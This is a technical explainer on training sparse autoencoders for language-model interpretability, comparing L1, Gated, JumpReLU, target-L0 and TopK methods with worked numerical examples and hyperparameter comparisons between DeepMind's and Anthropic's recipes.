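These weak latents also make L1 autoencoders look worse on a plot of L0 against error, because they raise L0 while adding almost nothing to the reconstruction. The Gated study suggests that setting the weakest values to zero after training might close some of the gap. This is easy to try before discarding an existing L1 autoencoder, as long as you measure the error again afterwards.

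### Gated autoencoders

The encoder in an L1 autoencoder both selects the active latents and estimates their strength. The penalty helps with selection but biases the estimates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated sparse autoencoder to separate the two tasks. Each latent has a gate, which opens when its own pre-activation is above zero, and a magnitude path, which supplies the value if the gate is open. In the earlier example, the gate would stay open even if its pre-activation shrank from 3 to 2.5, and the magnitude path could still supply 3.

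The loss has three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the positive gate pre-activations) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the gates only. Delisle and Tan point out that it sends no gradient to the scale and bias that set the latent values. In the third term, x̂_gate is a reconstruction made directly from the positive gate pre-activations. The on/off step has no useful gradient, so without this term the gate's own bias would receive a gradient only from the penalty, which always pushes the gate towards closing. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values don't influence the dictionary.

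The gate and the magnitude path share their encoder directions and differ only in scale and bias, so the design adds two parameters per latent. With this sharing, the two paths combined are equivalent to a JumpReLU. The extra reconstruction makes each training step take about 50% more compute, so the comparison used L1 autoencoders with 50% wider dictionaries.

Even so, at the same L0, the Gated autoencoders preserved the language model's predictions better at nearly every site tested in three models. At many sites, they needed only about half as many active latents to match L1, and γ was close to 1. Raters judged how interpretable 342 latents were without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This is reasonable evidence that the Gated latents were no harder to interpret,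 but not that they were easier. All the raters had worked on the study or were colleagues of people who had.

Correcting the latent values accounts for only a small part of the Gated autoencoder's improvement over the L1 autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a finished L1 autoencoder, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained new scales and biases for the latent values. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated autoencoder. The L1 penalty must therefore have affected the directions as well as the values, which correcting the values afterwards cannot undo. Letting the third term of the Gated loss update the decoder also made results worse, which fits the same explanation.

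In another experiment, Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept only the trained dictionaries and replaced each encoder with a slower search algorithm that picks the latents. The best L1 dictionary came from a run with an L0 of about 99, even when the algorithm could use only 30 latents per token. A strong L1 penalty may therefore damage the dictionary. The researchers also offer a more mundane explanation, which is that the L0 of 99 may include many very weak latents, in which case the dictionary wasn't trained for 99 meaningful ones.

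### Lowering L1 without becoming sparser

An L1 penalty depends on the scale of the latent values, so an autoencoder can reduce it without switching off any latents, by shrinking the values and lengthening the decoder directions to match. Training can keep doing this until the penalty is negligible. Rescaling doesn't reduce an L0 penalty, because it never makes a non-zero value zero.

The original fix is to hold every decoder direction at length 1, so that a smaller latent value always means a smaller contribution to the reconstruction. A looser version allows any length up to 1. This works just as well, because shrinking the latent values without changing the reconstruction requires longer directions.

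The other repair leaves the lengths free and changes the penalty. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal research notes from the AI company's interpretability team, multiplies each latent value by the length of its decoder direction:

penalty = λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

A latent with value 3 and a decoder direction of length 1 adds 3λ to the loss, and so does one with value 0.3 and a direction of length 10. After training, Anthropic multiplies each encoder row and its bias by the length of the matching decoder direction, then divides the direction by that length. The autoencoder's output doesn't change, and every direction now has length 1, which puts the latent values back on the usual scale.

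Anthropic considered the weighted penalty the most important improvement to its training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. With the whole new set-up, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. *Jumping Ahead* reports that Gated autoencoders also no longer needed periodic restarts of dead latents once they used the weighted penalty. Shrinkage remains, because the penalty on each active latent is still proportional to its contribution, and Anthropic listed it among the areas for improvement.

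Nor does it make L0 easy to set. Anthropic rescaled the activation vectors so that a given λ would mean roughly the same thing across models, then trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on two small models. This was the resulting L0:

| Place in the model | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

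At λ = 2, L0 varied by a factor of three between places. In the four-layer model's MLP, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 by a factor of ten but L1 by a factor of only 2.4. Anthropic also describes cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed L1 and the reconstruction error by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%. Two L1 runs can therefore have nearly the same value for every term of the training loss but differ substantially in the number of latents a reader has to inspect.

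### Merging features that occur together

An L0 penalty avoids shrinkage and the scaling loophole, but both penalties are lower when one latent merges several features. If two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur together with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 1). With a separate latent for each feature, both latents have the value 1, so L1 and L0 are both 2. A single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same vector with a value of √2, which reduces L1 to about 1.41 and L0 to 1.

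| Dictionary | Latent values | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One merged latent | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Merging reduces the L1 penalty by 29% and the L0 penalty by 50%. The gap widens if the features have similar directions. At an angle of about 26 degrees between them, the merged latent needs a value of 1.95, so merging reduces the L1 penalty by only 2.5% but still reduces the L0 penalty by 50%. L0 counts active latents regardless of their directions, and in that respect it creates a stronger incentive to merge.

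If two features never occur apart, it's debatable whether the merged latent is wrong, because nothing in the data separates them. The clearer failure comes when one feature also occurs alone. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "animal" and (0, 1) for "dog", so that a token about a cat has the vector (1, 0) and a token about a dog has (1, 1). This two-latent autoencoder reconstructs both perfectly:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Value on "cat" | Value on "dog" |
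|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 |

In the merged dictionary, exactly one latent is active on each token. If the two kinds of token are equally common, the average L0 is 1 and the average L1 is 1.21. With separate latents for "animal" and "dog", both averages would be 1.5. Since neither dictionary has any reconstruction error, the merged one has the lower loss for every positive λ. But latent 1 looks like an "animal" latent and doesn't activate on dogs, so anyone who used it to find text about animals would miss the text about dogs.

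Researchers call this feature absorption. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces it in small synthetic models that control how often features occur together. When the features' strengths vary, the absorbed latent sometimes fires weakly instead of staying silent. When the features only sometimes occur together, absorption depends on how strong the sparsity penalty is. A related kind of mixing, called hedging, occurs when L0 is too low.

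### Penalties between L1 and L0

A penalty can have a usable gradient near zero, like L1, and then level off for large values, like L0. Anthropic tested one such curve in early 2024, the hyperbolic tangent:

penalty = (A/B) × tanh(B f)

The penalty's slope near zero is A, so it pushes a barely active latent towards zero as strongly as L1 would with λ = A. The penalty flattens out towards a ceiling of A/B as activation grows, so it hardly pushes strongly active latents towards zero.

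Another family uses f^p, with p between 0 and 1. At p = 1 this is L1, at p = 1/2 it is the square root, and as p approaches 0 it approaches a count of active latents. Repeating the one-latent calculation with λ = 1, and with A = B = 1 for tanh, gives these values:

| Penalty | z = 3 | z = 1.2 | z = 0.6 | Active | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.75 |
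| tanh | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Square root (p = 0.5) | 2.85 | 0.94 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 |
| p = 0.2 | 2.96 | 1.11 | 0 | 2 | 0.37 |
| L0 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0 | 2 | 0.36 |

With these settings, tanh nearly eliminates shrinkage for the strong latent but leaves the weak one on. The square root penalty is very steep near zero, so it removes the weak latent. Under this penalty, a latent stays off until z reaches about 0.94, then jumps to a value of about 0.63, so it never takes a tiny nonzero value.

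In Anthropic's tests, tanh gave a better trade-off between L0 and the quality of the language model's predictions than L1 did, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to a larger number of latents that fired very often, the most frequent on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A and B over a wide range didn't help, and neither did small changes to the architecture.

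A plausible explanation is that L1 heavily penalizes a frequent, strongly active latent every time it fires, whereas the tanh penalty levels off as the activation grows. Anthropic considered a version of this explanation but found that it didn't fully fit, because a strong enough tanh penalty should then have removed the frequent latents, and it didn't. The team dropped the method. Plots of L0 against error can mislead, since tanh looked like a clear improvement on them until someone examined the latents.

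Later in 2024, Anthropic partly revised this judgement after comparing L1 with Gated and TopK autoencoders. The L1 and Gated runs had almost the same L0, 38 and 37. In the Gated run, 4,998 latents fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, compared with 360 in the L1 run, but only 8 fired on more than 1%, compared with 13 in the L1 run. Anthropic's researchers scored 100 latents without knowing which method had produced them and saw no clear difference. TopK runs with many active latents had dozens of very frequent latents with no apparent meaning, but sparser runs looked fine. The researchers concluded that the tanh results might not have been as bad as they first thought, at least for wide dictionaries with a low L0. This remains a guess, because they did not report a new tanh experiment.

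Small values of p also make the loss non-convex in the latent values, and training can get stuck in a poor solution if it starts with such a p. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues therefore begin at p = 1 and lower p steadily to 0.2 in the later part of training, a method they call p-annealing. Lowering p also changes the size of the penalty. A latent at 0.1 contributes 0.1 when p = 1 and 0.63 when p = 0.2. To compensate, the training program records recent latent values and adjusts λ at each step so that the total penalty on them stays the same.

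In tests on language models trained on records of chess and Othello games, autoencoders with p-annealing did better than standard L1 and about as well as Gated ones, with less computation. The board gives a set of properties that the models should represent, such as a knight on f3, so the tests could check whether any latent detects each one. It is less certain that the result carries over to ordinary text. *Aligned Training* (2026) used p-annealing on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and found that only about 73% of them stayed alive. Adding the paper's own method, which addresses a mismatch between encoder and decoder, reduced the dead share to nearly zero. The penalty's steep slope near zero may be part of why latents died, because it pushes hardest on those that have only just begun to fire.

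### How L1 compares now

By 2026, researchers used the L1 penalty mostly as a baseline. Delisle and Tan, for example, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty alongside Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders, and had to tune λ to bring L0 near 64.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compared L1 with TopK on a toy model that squeezes 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The toy model represents 22 of the features well and drops the rest. Each autoencoder had 128 latents, and a feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction closely matched it. Averages over three runs were:

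| Method | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |

TopK had lower error at similar L0 in both pairs, but L0 affected feature recovery more than the choice of method did. Each of the 32 features was present 5% of the time, so only 1.6 were active on average. With around ten active latents, both methods recovered under a quarter of the features, even though their reconstructions were better than with four.

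Bal also measured shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and refitting their values to minimise the error. In the L1 autoencoder with about four active latents, the values rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. In the matching TopK autoencoder, the average value hardly changed but refitting still cut the error by 65%, so shrinkage can't account for the whole 91%. If those percentages apply to the average errors in the table, the refitted L1 autoencoder would reconstruct better than the refitted TopK one, despite its worse dictionary. By contrast, the Gated study found that correcting the values in a real language model closed only a small part of the gap. The Gated result is the better guide for practical work, because Bal used a tiny model and refitted the latent values separately for each input, which gives far more freedom than one scale and bias per latent.

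Large training projects have moved to learned thresholds. Anthropic's set-up, as Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues described it in January 2025, gives each latent its own threshold and draws on the methods in *Jumping Ahead*. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for a widely used training library, calls JumpReLU state of the art and possibly better than BatchTopK, but says it may be harder to train.

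## How JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent

JumpReLU is an activation function with a separate cut-off for each latent. For a latent with pre-activation z and threshold θ,

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

An autoencoder with M latents therefore has M thresholds, which are trained along with the weights and biases. With the right θ, JumpReLU is the hard-thresholding rule that minimises the loss for a single latent under an L0 penalty. But θ is hard to learn, because no single token gives gradient descent any information about it. *Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a method for learning θ despite this, and Anthropic published a rather different one in January 2025.

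### "Is it on" and "how strong is it"

On a graph of a latent's value against its pre-activation, a ReLU is flat at zero up to the origin and then climbs at 45 degrees. Lowering the encoder bias slides this line to the right, so the latent needs a higher pre-activation to switch on, but its value also drops wherever it is still active. JumpReLU is flat at zero up to θ, jumps to θ, and then follows the original 45-degree line. Changing θ moves the jump without shifting the line.

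A threshold can remove false firings without lowering the values of true ones, which a ReLU with a lowered bias can't do. Google DeepMind (2024) says that the original design made it hard to balance detecting which features are present with estimating their strength.

The two jobs overlap, though. A latent fires when the dot product of its encoder row with x, plus its bias, exceeds θ. Raising both the bias and θ by 0.1 leaves it firing on exactly the same tokens, with values 0.1 higher. So a latent with a high threshold isn't necessarily selective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared autoencoders with different L0 and found that the average threshold was higher in the ones with more active latents, the reverse of what they expected. The encoder biases were higher too, which may explain it.

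### Why one token gives no gradient

The loss in *Jumping Ahead* is the reconstruction error plus λ for every active latent. If a latent's threshold θ rises from 1 to 1.01, a token with a pre-activation of 3 still activates it with the same value, and a token with a pre-activation of 0.4 still leaves it off. The loss jumps only for a token whose pre-activation is between 1 and 1.01. Plotted against θ, the loss on a single token is flat except for one step, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is undefined, and ordinary gradient descent would leave every threshold at its starting value.

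The average loss over many tokens behaves better. Let p(θ) be the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, so that a small increase of δ in θ switches the latent off on a share p(θ)·δ of tokens. On each of those tokens, the loss falls by λ because one fewer latent is active, and it rises by however much the latent was helping the reconstruction. Each token has its step in a different place, and over a large enough sample the steps merge into a smooth slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive it exactly:

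slope of the average loss = (E[I | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

where I = 2θ d · (x − x̂) and d is the latent's decoder direction, with length 1. E[I | z = θ] is the average of I over tokens whose pre-activation is right at the threshold. It measures how much the squared error would grow if the latent switched off on those tokens. λ is the penalty that switching off would save, and p(θ) is how common such tokens are.

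To see where I comes from, let e be what the other latents leave unreconstructed, and let r = d · e be its component along this latent's direction. The squared error is ‖e‖² with the latent off and ‖e‖² − 2θr + θ² with it on at a value of θ. Switching the latent off therefore raises the error by 2θr − θ². This equals 2θ d · (x − x̂) if x̂ includes half of the latent's contribution when z is exactly θ, which is the derivation's convention.

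For an isolated latent, whose direction no other latent overlaps and whose pre-activation is already the ideal value, r equals θ at the threshold. The cost of switching off is then 2θ² − θ² = θ², and the slope is

(θ² − λ) · p(θ)

If θ is below √λ, the slope is negative, so gradient descent raises θ. If θ is above √λ, the slope is positive and θ comes down. It settles at

θ = √λ

which is the cut-off that the one-latent calculation gave for an L0 penalty.

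Overlap between latents changes the threshold. If the other latents already account for a quarter of what this one would contribute, r is only 0.75θ. Switching this latent off then raises the error by 0.5θ², and the threshold settles at √(2λ), about 1.41 times as high as without overlap. If r is half of θ or less, the latent doesn't reduce the error at all on tokens at the threshold, and θ keeps rising whatever the value of λ. A single λ for the whole dictionary therefore leads to different thresholds for different latents.

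The density p(θ) affects the size of the slope, but not which θ satisfies the balance. If a latent has no pre-activations near its threshold, the slope is zero and θ does not change.

### Estimating the slope from a batch

A training program can't compute this slope directly, since it doesn't know p(θ) and a batch will contain practically no tokens with a pre-activation of exactly θ. It uses tokens close to the threshold as stand-ins. For a batch of N tokens and a window of total width ε centred on θ, the estimate is

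(1 / Nε) × sum of (I − λ) over the tokens inside the window

Statisticians call this kernel density estimation: estimating a density at a point by counting the samples around it.

In code, the method is a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial gradient where the real one is zero. The forward pass uses the true jump. Inside the window, the backward pass sets the derivative with respect to θ to −θ/ε for JumpReLU and to −1/ε for the on/off step in the penalty. Outside the window, it sets both to 0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging these artificial gradients over a batch gives exactly the estimate above. The method is therefore better justified than many straight-through estimators, because it approximates a real quantity.

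Here is one update for an isolated latent with λ = 1, θ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2. The window runs from 0.7 to 0.9, and the batch has five tokens:

| Pre-activation | In the window? | Latent | I | I − λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | no | on | ignored | 0 |
| 1.2 | no | on | ignored | 0 |
| 0.85 | yes | on | 0 | −1 |
| 0.75 | yes | off | 2 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | no | off | ignored | 0 |

The sum is −0.8. Nε = 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the estimated slope is also −0.8. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, θ rises from 0.8 to 0.88, towards its resting point of 1. If θ had started at 1.3, with tokens at 1.25 and 1.35 in its window, the estimate would have been +1.25 and θ would have fallen.

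The active token in the window has I = 0, because its reconstruction is already perfect, and the inactive one has I = 1.2. Neither value alone matches the latent's correct benefit of θ² = 0.64, but their average, 0.6, is close. The estimator therefore needs many tokens on both sides of the threshold.

### The width of the window

With ε = 0.05 in the example above, the window would contain no tokens and θ wouldn't move. Narrow windows also make the estimate noisy in real training, because few tokens fall inside them. Suppose a tenth of all tokens have pre-activations spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and θ lies in that range. A window of width 0.001 would contain about 4 tokens from a batch of 4,096. If only one token in a thousand fell in the range, the window would contain about one token every 24 batches.

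A wide window includes more tokens, but their pre-activations may be far from θ, which biases the estimate. If the pre-activations of an isolated latent are evenly spread across the window, the estimated slope is zero when θ² − θε/4 = λ, instead of when θ² = λ. With λ = 1, the threshold settles at 1.03 for ε = 0.2 and at 1.28 for ε = 2. The size and direction of the bias depend on how the pre-activations are spread, but an upward bias would fit Lieberum and colleagues' finding that a large ε gave autoencoders with good sparsity but worse reconstruction. They also found that with a small ε, the noise stopped the thresholds from training at all, and the autoencoders weren't sparse.

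*Jumping Ahead* uses ε = 0.001 for activation vectors with an average squared length of 1, a value chosen from sweeps over several layers and sites. The shape of the window seems to matter much less than its width. The paper uses a rectangle, which weights all tokens inside it equally, but triangular and Gaussian weightings gave similar curves of L0 against prediction loss.

The code trains the logarithm of θ, which keeps θ positive. It also applies a ReLU to the pre-activations before applying the threshold. The ReLU doesn't change the output, but when θ is less than half of ε, the window extends below zero, and without the ReLU negative pre-activations could distort the estimate.

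### The DeepMind recipe and Anthropic's

In the DeepMind recipe, the sparsity penalty sends an artificial gradient only to the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights train only to reduce reconstruction error. TopK trains its weights the same way, but it controls sparsity with a fixed rule instead of learned thresholds.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at three places in each of three layers. At the same L0, JumpReLU autoencoders consistently preserved the language model's predictions better than Gated ones, and they don't need the Gated design's second reconstruction. Five people rated 405 latents for interpretability and found the designs about equally good. So, at least on this model, the thresholds improved accuracy without visibly changing interpretability.

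Anthropic uses the same activation function and the same kind of window, but with a different penalty:

penalty = λ Σ_i tanh(4 f_i ‖d_i‖)

This is the hyperbolic tangent curve that Anthropic tested with ReLU autoencoders in early 2024 and dropped because the latents were hard to interpret. For a decoder direction of length 1, tanh(4f) is 0.38 at f = 0.1, 0.96 at f = 0.5 and 0.999 at f = 1. Any latent with a value above about 0.5 therefore adds almost the full λ to the loss, and the penalty is close to a count of active latents.

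Tanh has a slope, unlike a count, so the penalty lowers the values of active latents as well as acting on the thresholds. With λ = 20, an active latent with a value of 0.5 gets a downward push of 5.7, while one at 1.5 gets a push of only 0.002. Anthropic says it lets the gradient through the estimator reach all the model's parameters, whereas the DeepMind recipe restricts it to the thresholds. To prevent dead latents, Anthropic's recipe also sets a starting value for the encoder biases and adds a small penalty on inactive latents.

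| Setting | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for an active latent | λ | λ tanh(4f‖d‖) |
| What the penalty trains | thresholds only | all parameters |
| Scale of activation vectors | average squared length 1 | average length √n |
| Window width ε | 0.001 | 2 |
| Starting threshold | 0.001 | about 1.1 |
| Rise of λ from zero | first 10,000 steps | the whole run |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
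| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |

Here n is the number of entries in the activation vector. Anthropic's notes define t as the logarithm of the threshold and start it at 0.1, which, taken literally, gives a starting threshold of 1.1. For λ, the notes mention values "around 10" in one place and a default of 20 in another, so a sweep should cover both.

The team warns in the notes that it had not extensively tested each decision separately. The notes describe a set-up that worked for the team, with no benchmark against the DeepMind recipe, so readers can't tell from them which of the changes matter.

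### Why λ and ε can't be carried over

A λ of 20 is far larger than sensible values in the DeepMind recipe, mostly because the inputs are scaled differently. In that recipe, even λ = 1 would set an isolated latent's threshold to the typical length of the whole activation vector.

Anthropic's scaling gives activation vectors with 2,500 entries an average length of 50, compared with about 1 in the DeepMind recipe. Dividing every vector and latent value by 50 divides the squared error by 2,500. To keep the same balance between error and sparsity, λ has to fall by the same factor, from 20 to 0.008. ε is a distance between pre-activations, so it shrinks only by a factor of 50, from 2 to 0.04. The conversion also depends on the number of entries, which varies between language models. With 10,000 entries, a λ of 20 would correspond to 0.002.

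After conversion, Anthropic's ε is 0.04, still 40 times the DeepMind value. Its batch is also eight times as large, so about 320 times as many tokens fall in the window at each step, if the pre-activations have the same relative spread. Anthropic's recipe therefore has more bias but much less noise. The λ values aren't directly comparable either, because λ multiplies a curve that affects the encoder in Anthropic's recipe, but a count that affects only the thresholds in DeepMind's. Equal converted values needn't lead to equal L0, so switching recipes requires a new sweep of λ.

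The settings carry over reasonably well within the DeepMind recipe because it rescales the activation vectors. Lieberum and colleagues used the same ε and starting threshold for every autoencoder in *Gemma Scope*. It is easy to make the mistake of copying ε = 0.001 into code that doesn't rescale its inputs. If the vectors have an average length of 50, the window set by ε is then 50 times too narrow.

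### Why few people used the older recipe

Practitioners outside the large laboratories report that the DeepMind recipe is hard to get working. They say it needs around 2 billion tokens, and that L0 falls so little during roughly the first half of the run that changing λ seems to have no effect. They also say it fails in small synthetic models, where researchers like to test a method first. Most people used BatchTopK instead because it was easier to train and reconstructed about as well. These reports come from experience, not controlled comparisons, but they are consistent with how the recipe works.

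One reason for the delay could be that thresholds move slowly. The optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps so that, averaged over many steps, a parameter moves by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Here the parameter is the logarithm of θ, and the learning rate is 7 × 10⁻⁵. If λ is 0.0004, an isolated latent's threshold has to rise from 0.001 to 0.02, which increases its logarithm by 3.0. That takes at least 43,000 steps, or 175 million tokens, even if every step is upward. A rare latent takes far longer because its window is empty in most batches.

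The speed of the thresholds can't be the whole explanation, though. By the same arithmetic, a threshold in Anthropic's recipe needs about 7,000 steps to climb from 1.1 to √20, which is still 230 million tokens because the batches are larger. The more important difference is probably that the penalty in the DeepMind recipe can reduce L0 only by raising the thresholds, while Anthropic's can also lower the pre-activations of weakly active latents through the encoder weights and biases. L0 can therefore respond to λ before the thresholds have moved very far. People who have used both say that Anthropic's version responds to λ much as an L1 autoencoder does.

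### L0 that stays near the true value

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used Anthropic's recipe on synthetic activation vectors of 100 numbers, built from 50 known, correlated features. The true L0 was 11. They trained a series of JumpReLU autoencoders with different values of λ. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ and moved away from it only at the extremes, although they had expected it to fall steadily as λ rose. They attribute this "sticking" near the correct L0 to the training method.

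The slope formula suggests why this could happen. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is below 0.5 whenever its feature is absent and between 2 and 4 whenever it is present. Every threshold from 0.5 to 2 then makes the latent fire on the same tokens. Since an isolated latent's threshold settles at √λ, any λ from 0.25 to 4, a 16-fold range, gives the same firing frequency. The density p(θ) is also zero throughout the gap, so nothing pushes the threshold out of it. If most latents have such a gap, L0, which is the sum of their firing frequencies, will stay at the true value as λ changes.

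This would be very useful in a real language model, where nobody knows the true L0, because you could sweep λ and look for the plateau. But the effect depends on the gap, which is easy to find in the synthetic data because the features are at right angles to one another, so an absent feature adds nothing to a clean latent's pre-activation. In a real model, thousands of features overlap, and weak instances of a feature may be indistinguishable from interference. If they are, L0 changes whenever the threshold does.

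The same researchers also trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and their sweep produced L0 values from very low to well beyond 300. They still suspect a milder form of sticking, in which individual thresholds stay near sensible values even when the average L0 is too high. They note that at high L0 these autoencoders did better on sparse probing than BatchTopK ones, which have a single threshold for all latents. The spread of thresholds across latents also grew with L0, as expected if each latent learns its own threshold. This evidence is suggestive, but the two methods differ in their losses as well as their thresholds.

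Sticking isn't unique to JumpReLU either. Practitioners report that L1 autoencoders reach the true L0 of a toy model even more consistently. But L1 shrinks latent values and behaves very differently on real activations, so success on toy data is a weak reason to trust the L0 that a recipe reaches on its own.

### Training towards a chosen L0

With either recipe, L0 is an outcome of training, and getting a particular value means trying several values of λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give an alternative in an appendix. For a target of T active latents, they replace the penalty with

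penalty = λ (L0(x)/T − 1)²

This loss term penalises the squared relative distance between L0 and its target. With λ set to 1, autoencoders trained with several targets on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model reached final L0 values close to those targets. The curve of L0 against prediction loss was similar to that for the ordinary penalty, so choosing the sparsity in advance seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all.

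The loss works like an ordinary L0 penalty with a coefficient that corrects itself. Treating L0 as the average count for the moment, one more active latent adds about

2λ (L0/T − 1) / T

to the penalty. With λ = 1 and T = 100, this is 0.002 when L0 is 110, zero when L0 is exactly 100, and negative when L0 is below 100, so that thresholds fall and more latents switch on. Training normally ends slightly above the target, because at the target itself the penalty no longer opposes the reconstruction error, which nearly always favours more latents. If it takes an ordinary coefficient of 0.0004 to hold a layer at about 100 active latents, L0 will settle near 102.

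The formula, as printed, applies the squared penalty to each token's count of active latents. Averaged over tokens, this penalty equals the squared relative distance of the mean count from the target T, plus the variance of the count divided by T². With a target of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, the variance adds 0.16 to the penalty, as much as raising the mean from 100 to 140 would. The per-token version therefore discourages variation between tokens, which JumpReLU is supposed to allow. Averaging the count over the batch before applying the penalty avoids this.

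Later releases have adopted the idea on a large scale. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on every layer with L0 targets of 10 and 100, and on four selected layers in each model with targets of 10, 50 and 150. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that all the autoencoders use JumpReLU and a quadratic L0 penalty, plus an extra penalty on latents that fire too often. The team kept ε at 0.001 but raised λ from zero over 50,000 steps, five times as long as in the first *Gemma Scope*.

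Their penalty has a different scaling:

penalty = λ × (2/T) × (L0(x) − T)²

According to the text, the factor 2/T makes the slope at twice the target roughly match the slope of the ordinary L0 penalty, which is λ. The printed formula gives a slope of 4λ there, but a factor of 1/(2T) would give λ, so 2/T may be a misprint. Anyone reimplementing the loss from the paper should tune the penalty strength. In the DeepMind appendix version, the slope at twice the target is 2λ/T, so λ isn't comparable between the two versions.

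The target can also change during training. McDougall and colleagues start some multi-layer models from autoencoders already trained on single layers. The combined model begins with far more active latents than they want, so they set the target high at first and lower it over 50,000 steps. With an ordinary penalty, they would have had to guess a schedule for λ that had the same effect.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with targets of 80 and 160, keeping λ at 1.0 and ε at 0.001. The loss printed in their paper uses the ordinary L0 penalty, but if they scaled their inputs in the usual way, λ = 1 would switch off almost every latent under that loss. The settings only make sense with a penalty on the distance from the target. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes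 such a penalty, with the same λ and ε, for autoencoders that specialise in medical text. Its targets range from 20 to about 650.

As with BatchTopK, the L0 a run reaches can differ from its target, so it has to be measured. He and colleagues plot reconstruction quality against the target, which doesn't show how closely each run reached it. Google's page for one set of Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, groups them by target L0 into small (10–20), medium (30–60) and large (60–150), and refers users to each autoencoder's configuration file for the exact figure.

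Setting a target L0 may also hide useful information. If L0 sticks near a natural value in some layer, a sweep over λ could reveal that value, but a run with a target of 50 will end near 50 whether or not that suits the layer.

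## How TopK and BatchTopK fix the number of active latents

With an L1 or L0 penalty, researchers have to measure the number of active latents and adjust λ to correct it. TopK sets the number directly by keeping only the k largest pre-activations on each token, so L0 equals k from the first training step. Makhzani and Frey proposed this rule in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models. A later version, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens.

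### One token, step by step

Three lines define a TopK autoencoder:

f = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec))

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder computes all M pre-activations. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the latents that remain.

In the first worked example, the activation vector is x = (1.3, 1.5) and the latent directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Without biases, the pre-activations are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the largest, 1.98. This gives the same reconstruction as in that example, which used hand-picked biases to switch off latents 1 and 2.

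In the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the latents that TopK kept. Selecting a latent is an on/off decision with no useful slope, so the training program treats the selection as fixed. Latents 1 and 2 therefore get no gradient from the reconstruction error on this token, even if one of them would have been a better choice. A latent that TopK never selects never gets this gradient, which is why most TopK recipes add an auxiliary loss for dead latents.

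TopK avoids shrinkage because nothing in its loss penalises large values. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by keeping the active latents and the decoder fixed and refitting the latents' values to minimise the error. The values rose on average in ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, but not in TopK ones. Refitting improved reconstruction for both but closed only part of the gap between them, so avoiding shrinkage isn't TopK's only advantage.

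The k largest pre-activations aren't always the best k latents to combine. With k = 2, TopK would keep latents 2 and 3 in the example. They point in largely the same direction, so the reconstruction overshoots to (1.188, 3.084) and the error rises to 2.52. Latents 1 and 2 together would have reconstructed the vector exactly. In training, the gradient would lower the values of latents 2 and 3 until the reconstruction no longer included the same part of the vector twice, but it wouldn't directly train the encoder to choose latent 1.

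### Choosing k instead of λ

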